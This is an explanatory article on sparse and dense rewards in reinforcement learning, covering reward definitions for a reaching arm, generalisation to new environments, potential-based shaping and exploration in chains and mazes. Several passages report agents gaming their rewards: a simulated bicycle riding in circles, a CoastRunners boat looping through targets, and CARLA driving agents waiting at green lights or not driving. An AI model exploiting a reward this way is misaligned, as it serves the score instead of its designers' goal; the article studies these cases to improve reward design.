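# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning and how they fare in new environments

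## Rewards, environments and what it means for an environment to be new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A designer writes a rule that scores what happens, and the agent has to find behaviour that scores well without being shown the right actions. If the score separates good behaviour from bad only at rare moments, typically on reaching a goal, researchers call the reward sparse. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Designers often choose sparse rewards because they state the task without prescribing a method, and hope that what the agent learns will carry over to environments it has never met. Testing that hope requires clear definitions of both "sparse" and "new".

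### An arm and a target

Reacher is a standard task in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. A robot arm with two links and two joints moves in a plane and must bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, used this task to compare ways of writing a reward.

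The state fully describes the situation at one moment: where the arm is, how fast it is moving and where the target is. An agent's observation is what it sees of the state, which may be all or only part of it. In Reacher, the observation consists of the fingertip's position and velocity and the vector from fingertip to target. The agent's action is the torque it then applies to each joint. The simulated physics moves the arm into a new state, and the environment returns a single number, the reward.

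The rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation is its policy, in current systems usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected return. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and a rule for moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

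### Three rewards for one task

Vasan and colleagues wrote the reaching task in three ways, which differ in how fast and how well agents learn from them.

| Reward | Value at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | minus the distance from fingertip to target; +1 inside the target | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | when the fingertip reaches the target with near-zero velocity |

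In one failed attempt, the fingertip hovers a centimetre from the target for 1,000 steps. In another, it stays twenty centimetres away. With distances in metres, the distance reward gives returns of −10 and −200, so the agent can tell which attempt was better. The contact reward gives both attempts 0, so the agent can't tell them apart. The minimum-time reward is never zero, but both attempts have collected −1,000 by the thousandth step, so it doesn't separate them either. Vasan and colleagues call it an extreme form of sparse reward, because its value never changes and only the total over an episode distinguishes one attempt from another.

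That total is the time the arm took. If the arm runs out of time, it is moved to a new starting position while the target stays where it was, and the count continues with a penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the target after 25 steps has a return of −385.

Other researchers use "sparse" in the same way. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that steers towards a target orientation for diffraction measurements. The agent receives −1 per step and +100 when it reaches the target, which the paper calls a sparse reward.

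A general argument supports this usage. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) take any sparse reward and add a constant to it at every step. Every step now gives a reward, but the agent knows no more than before about which actions were good. They add that the best policy stays the same, which holds only if all episodes last equally long. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches a target, with a reward of 1 for arriving. Adding 1 per step makes it best to stay away from the target for as long as possible, while subtracting 1 per step makes it best to hurry. The −1 in the minimum-time reward therefore makes speed part of the task, but it gives a lost agent no direction.

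Arumugam and colleagues propose to measure the missing ingredient directly. For each state, compare the returns that follow one particular action with the returns that follow the policy's usual mix of actions, and average the difference over the states and actions that occur:

I(A; Z | S) = E[ D_KL( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ) ]

Here A is the action, Z the return and S the state, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ. They call a task information-sparse if this quantity stays below some small ε for every policy the agent might start with. If an arm moving at random never touches the target, this quantity is zero under both the contact and the minimum-time reward, because every torque leads to the same return. Under the distance reward, almost any torque changes the return a little.

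### Putting a number on sparsity

A cruder measure that is much easier to compute is the share of steps on which a random policy gets a reward above 0.01. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2022) measured this over 100,000 steps in *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse*. For Reacher with the contact reward, the share was 5% in the easy version and 1% in the hard one, where the target is smaller. For balancing a pole on a cart, it was 92% with a graded reward and 4% with a sparse one.

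The threshold of 0.01 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, as in the Control Suite. If applied unchanged to the minimum-time reward, it gives 0%, which is perhaps tolerable. But it would give the distance reward, which is negative everywhere outside the target, the same 5% as the contact reward, and that is plainly wrong.

In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) avoid the problem by comparing rewards with a base reward, the value that most transitions share. They define reward density as the fraction of all possible transitions whose reward is above the base, and call a task's rewards sparse if this fraction is positive but far below 1. The diffractometry reward fits this definition because its base is −1 and the +100 is above it. With the pure minimum-time reward, no step gives more than −1, so the fraction is zero. This reward fits if one treats the end of an episode as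 a resting state that gives a reward of 0 forever, a convention that Pignatelli and colleagues also use. In practice, it is simpler to measure the starting policy's hit rate, which is how often it reaches the target.

None of these counts measures difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small environment with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, then removed up to four unrewarded ones. Each removal raised the reward density, which went from 3/101 to 3/97, but random exploration found the exit less often because the removed transitions had helped it get there. In experiments by Queeney and colleagues, a random policy got a non-negligible reward on 68% of steps in a simulated swimming task, yet none of their algorithms learned anything there in a million steps. In a task of spinning an object with a simulated finger, the random policy's share rounded to 0%, but the best algorithm raised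 the return from 3 to 772 out of 1,000.

What a frequent reward pays for matters as well. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, had agents cross a grid along an invisible path, where a wrong step sent them back to the start. They changed only the reward and tried five kinds of network with memory:

- With +1 on success and nothing else, the agents succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes, depending on the network.
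- With +0.1 for each step of progress along the path, they succeeded in 26% to 75%.
- With a tiny payment for re-entering tiles they already knew, about as frequent as the progress reward but irrelevant to the task, they succeeded in 2% to 7%.

The irrelevant reward was too small to change which policy was best, but agents still performed worse with it than when rewards were very rare. The task depends heavily on memory, so the percentages would not transfer to a robot arm. Still, the result clearly shows that a reward can be frequent and useless, which is why "dense" should mean informative at most steps, not merely non-zero.

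### Rare, late and hard to attribute

Rewards are sparse when informative ones come rarely, and delayed when they come long after the actions responsible for them. If a slow sensor reports the arm's distance to the target fifty steps late, the feedback is delayed but not sparse, because the agent still receives it at every step. The contact reward is both sparse and delayed, since it comes rarely and well after the torques that brought the fingertip to the target.

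Molinghen and Lenaerts varied the delay of rewards while holding their density fixed. In their grid world, several agents must block laser beams so that the others can pass, and there is normally no reward for getting past a beam. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam and gave it either immediately or one to four steps later. Over 30 runs per setting, the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came. Even a four-step delay is short compared with a 1,000-step episode.

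Rare rewards and late rewards make learning difficult in different ways. Before the arm has ever touched the target, its problem is exploration. It has to reach the target by chance, and no method of analysing past attempts can help when all of them look alike. If it then touches the target at step 640, it faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of the 640 pairs of torques contributed to the success. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a toy task in which only the first choice affects the outcome. An agent that receives only the final reward can't immediately tell that the later choices made no difference. Arumugam and colleagues point out that sparse rewards cause both problems, which is one reason people treat them as the same. A remedy for exploration, such as a wider search, can still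 leave the agent unable to determine which of its moves mattered.

### A family of environments

Whether an environment is new depends on which environments the agent trained on. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of environments indexed by a context, which is a label or list of numbers that stays fixed within an episode and determines everything about the environment except the available actions. For a robot arm, the context might list the target's position, the friction in the joints, the colour of the table and the placement of obstacles. The designer picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing. An environment is new if its context was not in the training set, so moving the target creates a new environment only if the agent did not train on the resulting context.

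In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from the AI company OpenAI, the context is a random seed from which a program builds a level. Environments built this way are called procedurally generated. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps and test it on the full range of levels.

A difference between the training and test environments is a distribution shift. Kirk and colleagues sort shifts by the part of the environment that varies, and for the arm the kinds look like this:

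- **Layout** (the states in which the agent can find itself): an obstacle now stands between the starting position and the target.
- **Appearance** (the observation): the agent sees through a camera, and the table has changed from white to brown.
- **Dynamics** (how actions change the state): a joint has grown stiff, and the same torque moves it less.
- **Goal** (the reward function): the target lies in a part of the plane where it never lay during training.

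A single policy can serve many goals only if its observation indicates the current one. In Reacher, the observation includes the vector to the target; without it, the arm could at best search. Research has covered some kinds of shift more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the layout or other aspects of the state, and only 19 vary the dynamics. Real deployments tend to combine several kinds of shift. For example, a policy that moves from a simulator to a physical arm meets different friction and different images at once, usually with the same goal.

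Shifts also differ in size. Suppose an agent trains in some episodes with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, and in others with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has seen only separately. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to handle it.

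Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts. This gap can be misleading when rewards are sparse, because a robot arm that never finds the target in either training or testing has a gap of zero.

### Learning there, acting there, adapting there

The claim that an agent with a sparse reward "struggles in a new environment" can mean several things, and sparsity plays a different role in each.

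The agent may be trained from scratch in the new environment, starting with random weights. The problems of hit rates and credit assignment then apply in full. The agent has no earlier learning to carry over, so a failure is not evidence about generalisation.

The agent may instead act in the new environment without further learning, and researchers call its performance there zero-shot generalisation. The policy ordinarily chooses actions without using rewards as input, so a dense reward in the new environment would give it no more guidance than a sparse one. The reward affects this agent only through training. The exception is a policy with memory, which can take earlier rewards in the same episode as input and adjust its actions. Kirk and colleagues still count this as zero-shot. They concentrate on zero-shot generalisation partly because current algorithms are often too slow and too unsafe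 to learn during deployment. Even an agent that will keep learning has to perform tolerably well when it is first deployed.

The last possibility is that the agent adapts by continuing to train from its existing policy. If the new environment supplies a sparse reward, how much it helps depends on how often the old policy still succeeds. An arm with a slightly stiff joint will probably still touch the target and can improve from there, but an arm facing an obstacle it cannot get around will receive only zeros, as an untrained arm would.

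Often the new environment supplies no reward, because the reward depends on the target's exact position, which is available in the simulator but can't be measured in the real workshop. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) continue training the policy without a reward, using self-supervision, a learning signal computed from the agent's own data. They report significant improvements in simulated control, in the 3D game environment ViZDoom and on real robots with an uncalibrated camera. When the new environment supplies no reward, whether the training reward was sparse or dense makes no difference to how the agent can learn there.

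## Why designers choose sparse rewards

Agents usually learn faster from dense rewards, and most designers use them. The benefits of a sparse reward have to outweigh the slower learning. People often confuse the three main arguments for sparse rewards. Only one directly implies that a policy will transfer to new environments, and it has the weakest support.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

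In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto tell designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A reward of +1 when a robot arm touches its target fits this advice, because the designer can check for contact without knowing how the arm should move. The advice is hard to follow. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their textbook agents.

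A reward that only states the goal tends to stay correct when the layout changes. Touching the target is still the aim after someone puts an obstacle in the way, whereas a bonus for moving in a straight line would then reward the wrong behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and how the same reward can produce undesired behaviour in a scenario they did not think of, such as a new type of terrain. But a correct statement of the goal doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on it will reach the goal somewhere new.

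Leaving out the "how" is also a drawback, because designers often care how a task is done. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Nine policies for a humanoid robot earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. These rewards were not sparse, but a sparse reward would specify even less about how the robot should do the task.

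Sparse rewards can avoid bias from the designer's guesses about how a task should be done. Vasan and colleagues note that dense rewards reflect the behaviour their designer prefers and can steer the agent towards a worse solution. If the designer rewards a robot arm for every centimetre it moves closer to its target, the arm may never discover that a wider swing gets there sooner. This argument concerns how well the policy performs in the environment where it was trained. It extends to new environments only if the designer's guess suits the training environment better than the new one.

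The exploration argument is that an agent without guidance has to search widely, and the variety it meets teaches it a policy that copes with more situations. Vasan and colleagues accept the premise that sparse rewards demand extensive exploration. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) come close to the conclusion, asserting that driving policies trained on dense rewards "often overfit and fail to generalize". But they explain the failure on unseen roads with the bias argument, that agents exploit quirks of the dense reward that don't match the real objective.

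The claim that wide exploration improves generalisation therefore needs its own evidence, and it could fail in two obvious ways. A task can require wide exploration that the agent never manages, as when a robot arm jitters around its starting position for a million steps. Even an agent that has explored all of its training environment won't have seen a brown table if all the tables there were white.

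### A bicycle and a boat

Dense rewards can produce very bad behaviour even when the environment stays the same. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half. Riding in a circle of the right size is also physically stable.

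OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2016 with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, which seems a reasonable proxy for racing well. The agent found a loop through three of the targets and kept circling it, collecting more points than it would have by finishing the race.

In both cases the agent could collect an intermediate reward repeatedly without getting closer to what the designers wanted. A single reward at the finish would have prevented this, but the agents might never have reached it. Both failures appeared during training, so they support the bias argument but give no evidence about generalisation.

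### Tuning rewards by trial and error

A designer who sees an agent riding in circles will change the reward and train again. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers. They received answers about eight publications, and in all eight cases the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

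Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes Eureka, a system in which a language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the reward function that worked best. In one round on a button-pressing task, success rates across eight candidates ranged from 0% to 89%.

Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward tuned this way is good in general or only for the algorithm its designer used. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The sparse version gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

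Researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents fed themselves. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, either the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, and agreement was again mostly near zero, with a high of 0.25. One reward led to a cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. For two of the four algorithms, the plain sparse reward was the best of the 107.

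In a second study, 30 people with research or course experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same task. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% used a shaped reward. Among the 22 whose designs allowed a test for overfitting, 15 (68%) had tried and abandoned a reward that worked much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

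The study also tested the rewards in different environments, which is a separate issue from overfitting to an algorithm. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, without training an agent, and checked whether it fed the agent as well as the best policy for the sparse reward. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for every step the agent spent hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

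The designer's statement of the task became incorrect when the layout changed, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn can happen. This is the best support here for the specification argument, though it comes from a single grid world. Most participants had judged each situation by how good it seemed, without working out how much reward the agent could accumulate by staying in it.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

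Defenders of dense rewards can reply that Randløv and Alstrøm simply chose the wrong kind. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in reward shaping to intermediate rewards of the wrong form, and they supplied a safe one. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For moving from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task's own reward,

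F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The cyclist gets a reward for riding towards the goal, which raises the potential, and a penalty of about the same size for riding away, which lowers it. Going in circles therefore gains the cyclist nothing.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

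The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. Only the two ends remain. If G is the original return and G′ the return with shaping, then

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

At the goal the distance is zero, so Φ(s_T) is zero and the middle term disappears. It also disappears if the episode never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γ^T goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same argument works from any other state, so the best action there doesn't change either.

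A time limit can break the guarantee if the designer treats running out of time as a true end of the episode, because the leftover term then rewards the agent for stopping near the goal. Setting the final potential to zero fixes this.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse result, that any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

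The theorem counters the bias argument with respect to the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy quickly. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared several rewards with the same best policy on a simulated chain of 60 states. Agents that received an equal bonus at each of 19 subgoals learned more slowly than agents with no subgoals, while bonuses that grew towards the goal sped up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found in experiments on a humanoid robot that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, though it was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms.

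The Q-learning algorithm estimates the future reward that each action will bring in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving such a learner potential-based shaping has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and adding the potential, Φ(s), to its initial estimates. The potential is thus the designer's initial guess about which states are good, and the learner has to correct it from experience wherever it is wrong.

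### A new wall across the route

A change of environment can make that guess wrong. In a grid of one-metre cells, an agent is 10 metres west of the goal. Reaching the goal earns +1 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, γ is 0.99, and Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal in metres. On open ground, each step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of slightly more than 1, and a learner soon reaches it.

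Now someone builds a pocket-shaped wall across the route, open towards the agent, with its closed end 2 metres short of the goal. From the closed end, the agent has to walk 3 metres back, 2 to the side, 5 forward and 2 in to reach the goal, a total of twelve steps.

The theorem still holds, and leaving the pocket is still the best policy. An agent that pushes against the closed end forever collects shaping rewards with a discounted sum of 2. An agent that goes round collects the same 2 plus the discounted reward at the goal, for a total of about 2.90.

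A learner that hasn't yet found the goal doesn't know about the 2.90. Its immediate rewards in the pocket are these:

- pushing against the wall: 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = +0.02
- taking one step back: 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97

A Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at zero and usually takes the action with the highest estimate will keep pushing against the wall and can leave only by random exploratory moves. It needs five of these moves, each taking it further from the goal, before the shaping begins to favour the way round the wall. In Wiewiora's terms, its initial estimates are minus the distance to the goal, which is below the true value everywhere because no true value here is negative. He warns that a learner whose estimates are below their true values may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the environment to find a goal.

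If the task's own reward is −1 per step, as in the minimum-time task, pushing against the wall earns −0.98. The estimated value of pushing falls with each attempt, and the learner eventually tries something else. If the only reward is +1 at the goal, with no shaping, pushing and retreating both earn 0, so the reward neither encourages the learner to stay in the pocket nor guides it out.

If Φ were minus the walking distance around the wall, the shaping would lead the agent out of the pocket. But the designer would have to know where the wall is, and in a new environment often nobody does. The example applies only to an agent that is still learning. Whether a finished policy walks into the pocket depends on what it learned before.

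### A simpler reward for driving

Reward designers for self-driving cars have relied heavily on dense rewards with many terms. Roach, a widely used driving agent for the CARLA simulator, learns from a sum of rewards for staying close to the speed, position and orientation that hand-written rules compute as desirable at each moment. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained on this reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so a car that waits through the short green phase can soon earn that reward again.

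They replaced the sum with a single source of reward:

r_t = RC_t × ∏p_t − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each factor p_t is normally 1, but it drops below 1 and reduces the reward if the car breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode, and T subtracts a further 1 for collisions and for running red lights. A car can collect at most 100 points on a route, so it cannot keep earning reward indefinitely. Jaeger and colleagues adopt the specification argument almost word for word, saying that the reward should specify what to do and not how.

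They trained agents on both rewards with the same algorithm and varied the mini-batch size, the number of simulated steps used in each policy update. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

At the usual batch size, the complex reward was better, which fits the common view that simple rewards give too little feedback. With larger batches, the simple reward was better. Agents trained on Roach's reward ended up not driving at all on many routes, since a stationary car still earns the rewards for position and orientation. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches smooth the updates and make it harder to escape such local optima.

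Larger batches allow many simulators to run in parallel. The route-completion agent scored 64 after 300 million training steps, 30 times more than in earlier work. That is 42 points above Roach as originally configured, but the margin reflects more data and better training settings as well as a different reward. When each reward was used at its better batch size, the scores were 38 and 34, with standard deviations of 3 and 7 across five training runs, so the difference is hardly decisive. The evidence is stronger that performance with the simple reward kept improving with scale, at least with this algorithm. A hand-written, rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios still scored higher, at 73.

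CaRL's reward is simpler than Roach's, but it is still dense by the definition used here, because the car receives some reward on nearly every step in which it advances. It resembles shaping with a good potential. If the car breaks no rules, its rewards add up to the share of the route completed, and because the route follows the road, progress along it doesn't lead into a dead end the way reducing straight-line distance to the goal can. A sparse version would reward the car only on arrival. For a second simulator, nuPlan, where episodes continue after the car has finished its route, Jaeger and colleagues also added a constant bonus for every moment without a major infraction.

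The results support the bias argument, because removing the designers' rules about speed and position removed the incentive to wait at green lights and let the agents benefit from more training. The results do not show whether such agents drive better in unfamiliar places, because Jaeger and colleagues allowed training in the test towns and did not test the agents in new ones.

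## How learning from a sparse reward starts and why it stalls

With a sparse reward, an agent usually learns nothing useful until it reaches the goal for the first time. After that, its estimates can improve quickly. How long the first success takes depends on how often the untrained policy reaches the goal, and the environment affects that rate as much as the reward does.

### Before the first success

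For every state s and action a, a Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward is +1 at the goal. Until the agent reaches the goal, every term in the bracket is zero, so the estimates stay at zero no matter how many steps the agent takes.

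Policy-gradient methods, the other large family of algorithms, directly raise the probability of actions that led to high returns. If every return is zero, the probabilities don't change. These methods usually subtract an average return, so a batch of attempts that all return −1,000 doesn't change them either. A Q-learner that receives −1 per step does slightly better because it moves on to untried actions, as in the walled pocket, but the rewards still don't direct it toward the goal.

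*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) explains why learning stalls when an agent has only ever received zeros. The expected return looks flat to the agent, so an optimiser has no slope to climb. The sensible response is to treat all actions as equally good and choose among them at random, but random behaviour has already failed to find the reward. The paper defines an environment as sparse if a policy that picks every action with equal probability has almost no chance of a reward. The reward may be far away, or close by but available for only a few steps.

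The best-known example of sparse rewards is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to fetch a key and carry it back to a door just to leave the first room. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did very well on several other Atari games but never scored above zero in this one during training.

### A chain of choices

A simple chain shows how long an agent can wait for its first reward. The agent makes L choices in a row, each between a right action and a wrong one. A wrong action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and L right actions in a row earn 1. A random policy succeeds with probability (1/2)^L, so it needs 2^L episodes on average to succeed once. That is 1,024 episodes for L = 10 and about 1.05 million for L = 20. Even after 1,024 episodes with L = 10, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never succeeded.

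Now suppose the agent gets +1 for each right action and −1 for a wrong one. With only two actions, each mistake reveals the right one, so the agent fails at most L times. On average it fails about five times on the ten-step chain and ten times on the twenty-step chain.

The −1 alone would be enough, because it pushes the estimate for the wrong action below zero and the learner picks the other action from then on. This penalty arrives at most once per episode, just like the reward at the goal, but it reduces the learning time from a million episodes to twenty failures. With a constant −1 per step, the best policy here would be to fail at once, since an immediate mistake would total −1 and a perfect run −10. The minimum-time reward works for the robot arm because only reaching the target ends the episode.

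### How a success spreads backwards

When the agent first completes the ten-step chain, only its estimate for the tenth choice changes. It had updated the ninth a moment earlier, when the tenth was still worth zero. The ninth estimate can rise only when the agent makes that choice again and arrives in a state that now has a positive value. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, three successes in a row would change the estimates for the right actions like this:

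| After success | Eighth choice | Ninth choice | Tenth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In practice, failures come between the successes. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate, and guesses when the two are equal, never gets the tenth choice wrong again after its first success. But it has to guess the other nine correctly before the ninth choice gains any value, which takes another 512 episodes on average. The eighth then takes 256, and so on down to 2 for the first. Including the 1,024 episodes needed for the first success, the average total is 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 episodes.

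The learner spends about half of this time exploring before its first success. If it then updated its estimates from the last step of that episode to the first, it could raise all ten in one pass and finish after about 1,024 episodes. Perfect credit assignment can therefore cut the learning time on this chain only by about half.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, also note that the agent has to pass the reward back along the entire sequence of actions, which can be very slow when the sequence is long. One remedy they discuss is to let the agent choose among longer skills, such as going to a door, so that fewer decisions lie between the start and the reward. Another common remedy is a replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the algorithm can repeatedly train on random samples of them. One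 success can then spread through the estimates without the agent having to repeat it.

Once an agent has found the goal, discounting also favours shorter paths to it. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that in a task with a single rewarded goal, the shortest path earns the highest return. Since the best policy takes no detours, they speed up the search by penalising the agent for detours on the way to a reward. They report faster learning in grid worlds, 3D mazes, Atari games and simulated robotics. The method would not help in the chain, which has no detours to remove.

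### The same reward in different environments

The chain is so hard because every mistake is fatal. Keep the reward at the end and change only the consequence of a wrong action, and the average number of steps a random policy needs to reach the goal changes enormously:

| A wrong action … | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the agent where it is | 20 | 40 |
| moves the agent one step back | 110 | 420 |
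| ends the episode | about 2,000 | about 2.1 million |

In the second row, an agent at the start that makes a wrong choice stays there. In the third, the count includes all the failed episodes. The reward is the same in all three rows, so knowing that it is sparse helps a designer very little in predicting how long learning will take.

Catacora Ocana and colleagues list two features of environments that help and seven that hurt. The harmful ones include states that end an episode early, as in the last row, and having to retrace one's steps, as with the key and the door in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The room looks almost the same with and without the key, so an agent that gets exploration bonuses for unfamiliar situations earns little for walking back. In one experiment, such an agent discovered around 15 rooms when it had six lives per episode. It had learned to die right after taking the key,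 which put it back at the start with the key in hand. With a single life, it never left the first room.

Randomness can also hurt learning. Catacora Ocana and colleagues tested a curiosity-driven agent in a maze of seven rooms with a jewel in the last one. When the agent's actions always took effect, it learned to collect the jewel in nearly every episode. When the maze instead had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous move, whatever the agent chose, the agent never found the jewel in 40,000 episodes and rarely got beyond the first room. Each condition had only three runs, but the difference was large. Most of the evidence on the harmful features comes from agents with exploration bonuses, so it shows more about how those bonuses fail than about how agents learn without them.

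If designers can start an episode in any state and the agent can undo its moves, they can use a reverse curriculum, in which the agent starts next to the goal and then from progressively further away. On the ten-step chain, a learner that starts just before the tenth choice needs two episodes on average to get it right. Starting before the ninth takes about two more, because the learner already knows the tenth. The whole chain takes about 20 episodes instead of 1,024.

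Florensa and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 and tested it on a simulated arm with seven joints. The arm had to put a ring on a peg in one task, and insert a key into a lock and turn it in the other. A standard algorithm made no progress on either task, but learned both with the reverse curriculum. However, the designer must already know a state in which the task is complete. The algorithm finds its starting states by moving outwards from there, so it fails if the agent can reach the goal only through a step it can't reverse, such as jumping off a cliff it can't climb. A simulator can place the key in the lock at the start of an episode, but someone would have to do this by hand for a physical robot.

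### Slower learning and faster arms

The best controlled comparison of a sparse reward's drawbacks and benefits is Vasan and colleagues' study of the two-jointed reaching arm. They trained agents on the distance, contact and minimum-time rewards, with 30 runs for each and the same algorithm settings throughout. The algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic, which learns value estimates from a replay buffer and trains a policy to choose highly valued actions while keeping some randomness.

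As most researchers would expect, agents learned fastest with the distance reward, somewhat more slowly with the contact reward, and most slowly with the minimum-time reward, where results also varied most between runs.

The finished policies ranked differently when Vasan and colleagues ran each for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps and measured how long the arm took to reach the target and how long it stayed there. Policies trained on the minimum-time reward arrived about three times faster on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on the target longer. Even when scored by the distance reward, they did about as well on the easy task as policies trained on that reward, and better on the hard one. Policies trained on the distance or contact reward did poorly at the minimum-time task because they struggled to stop the arm on the target.

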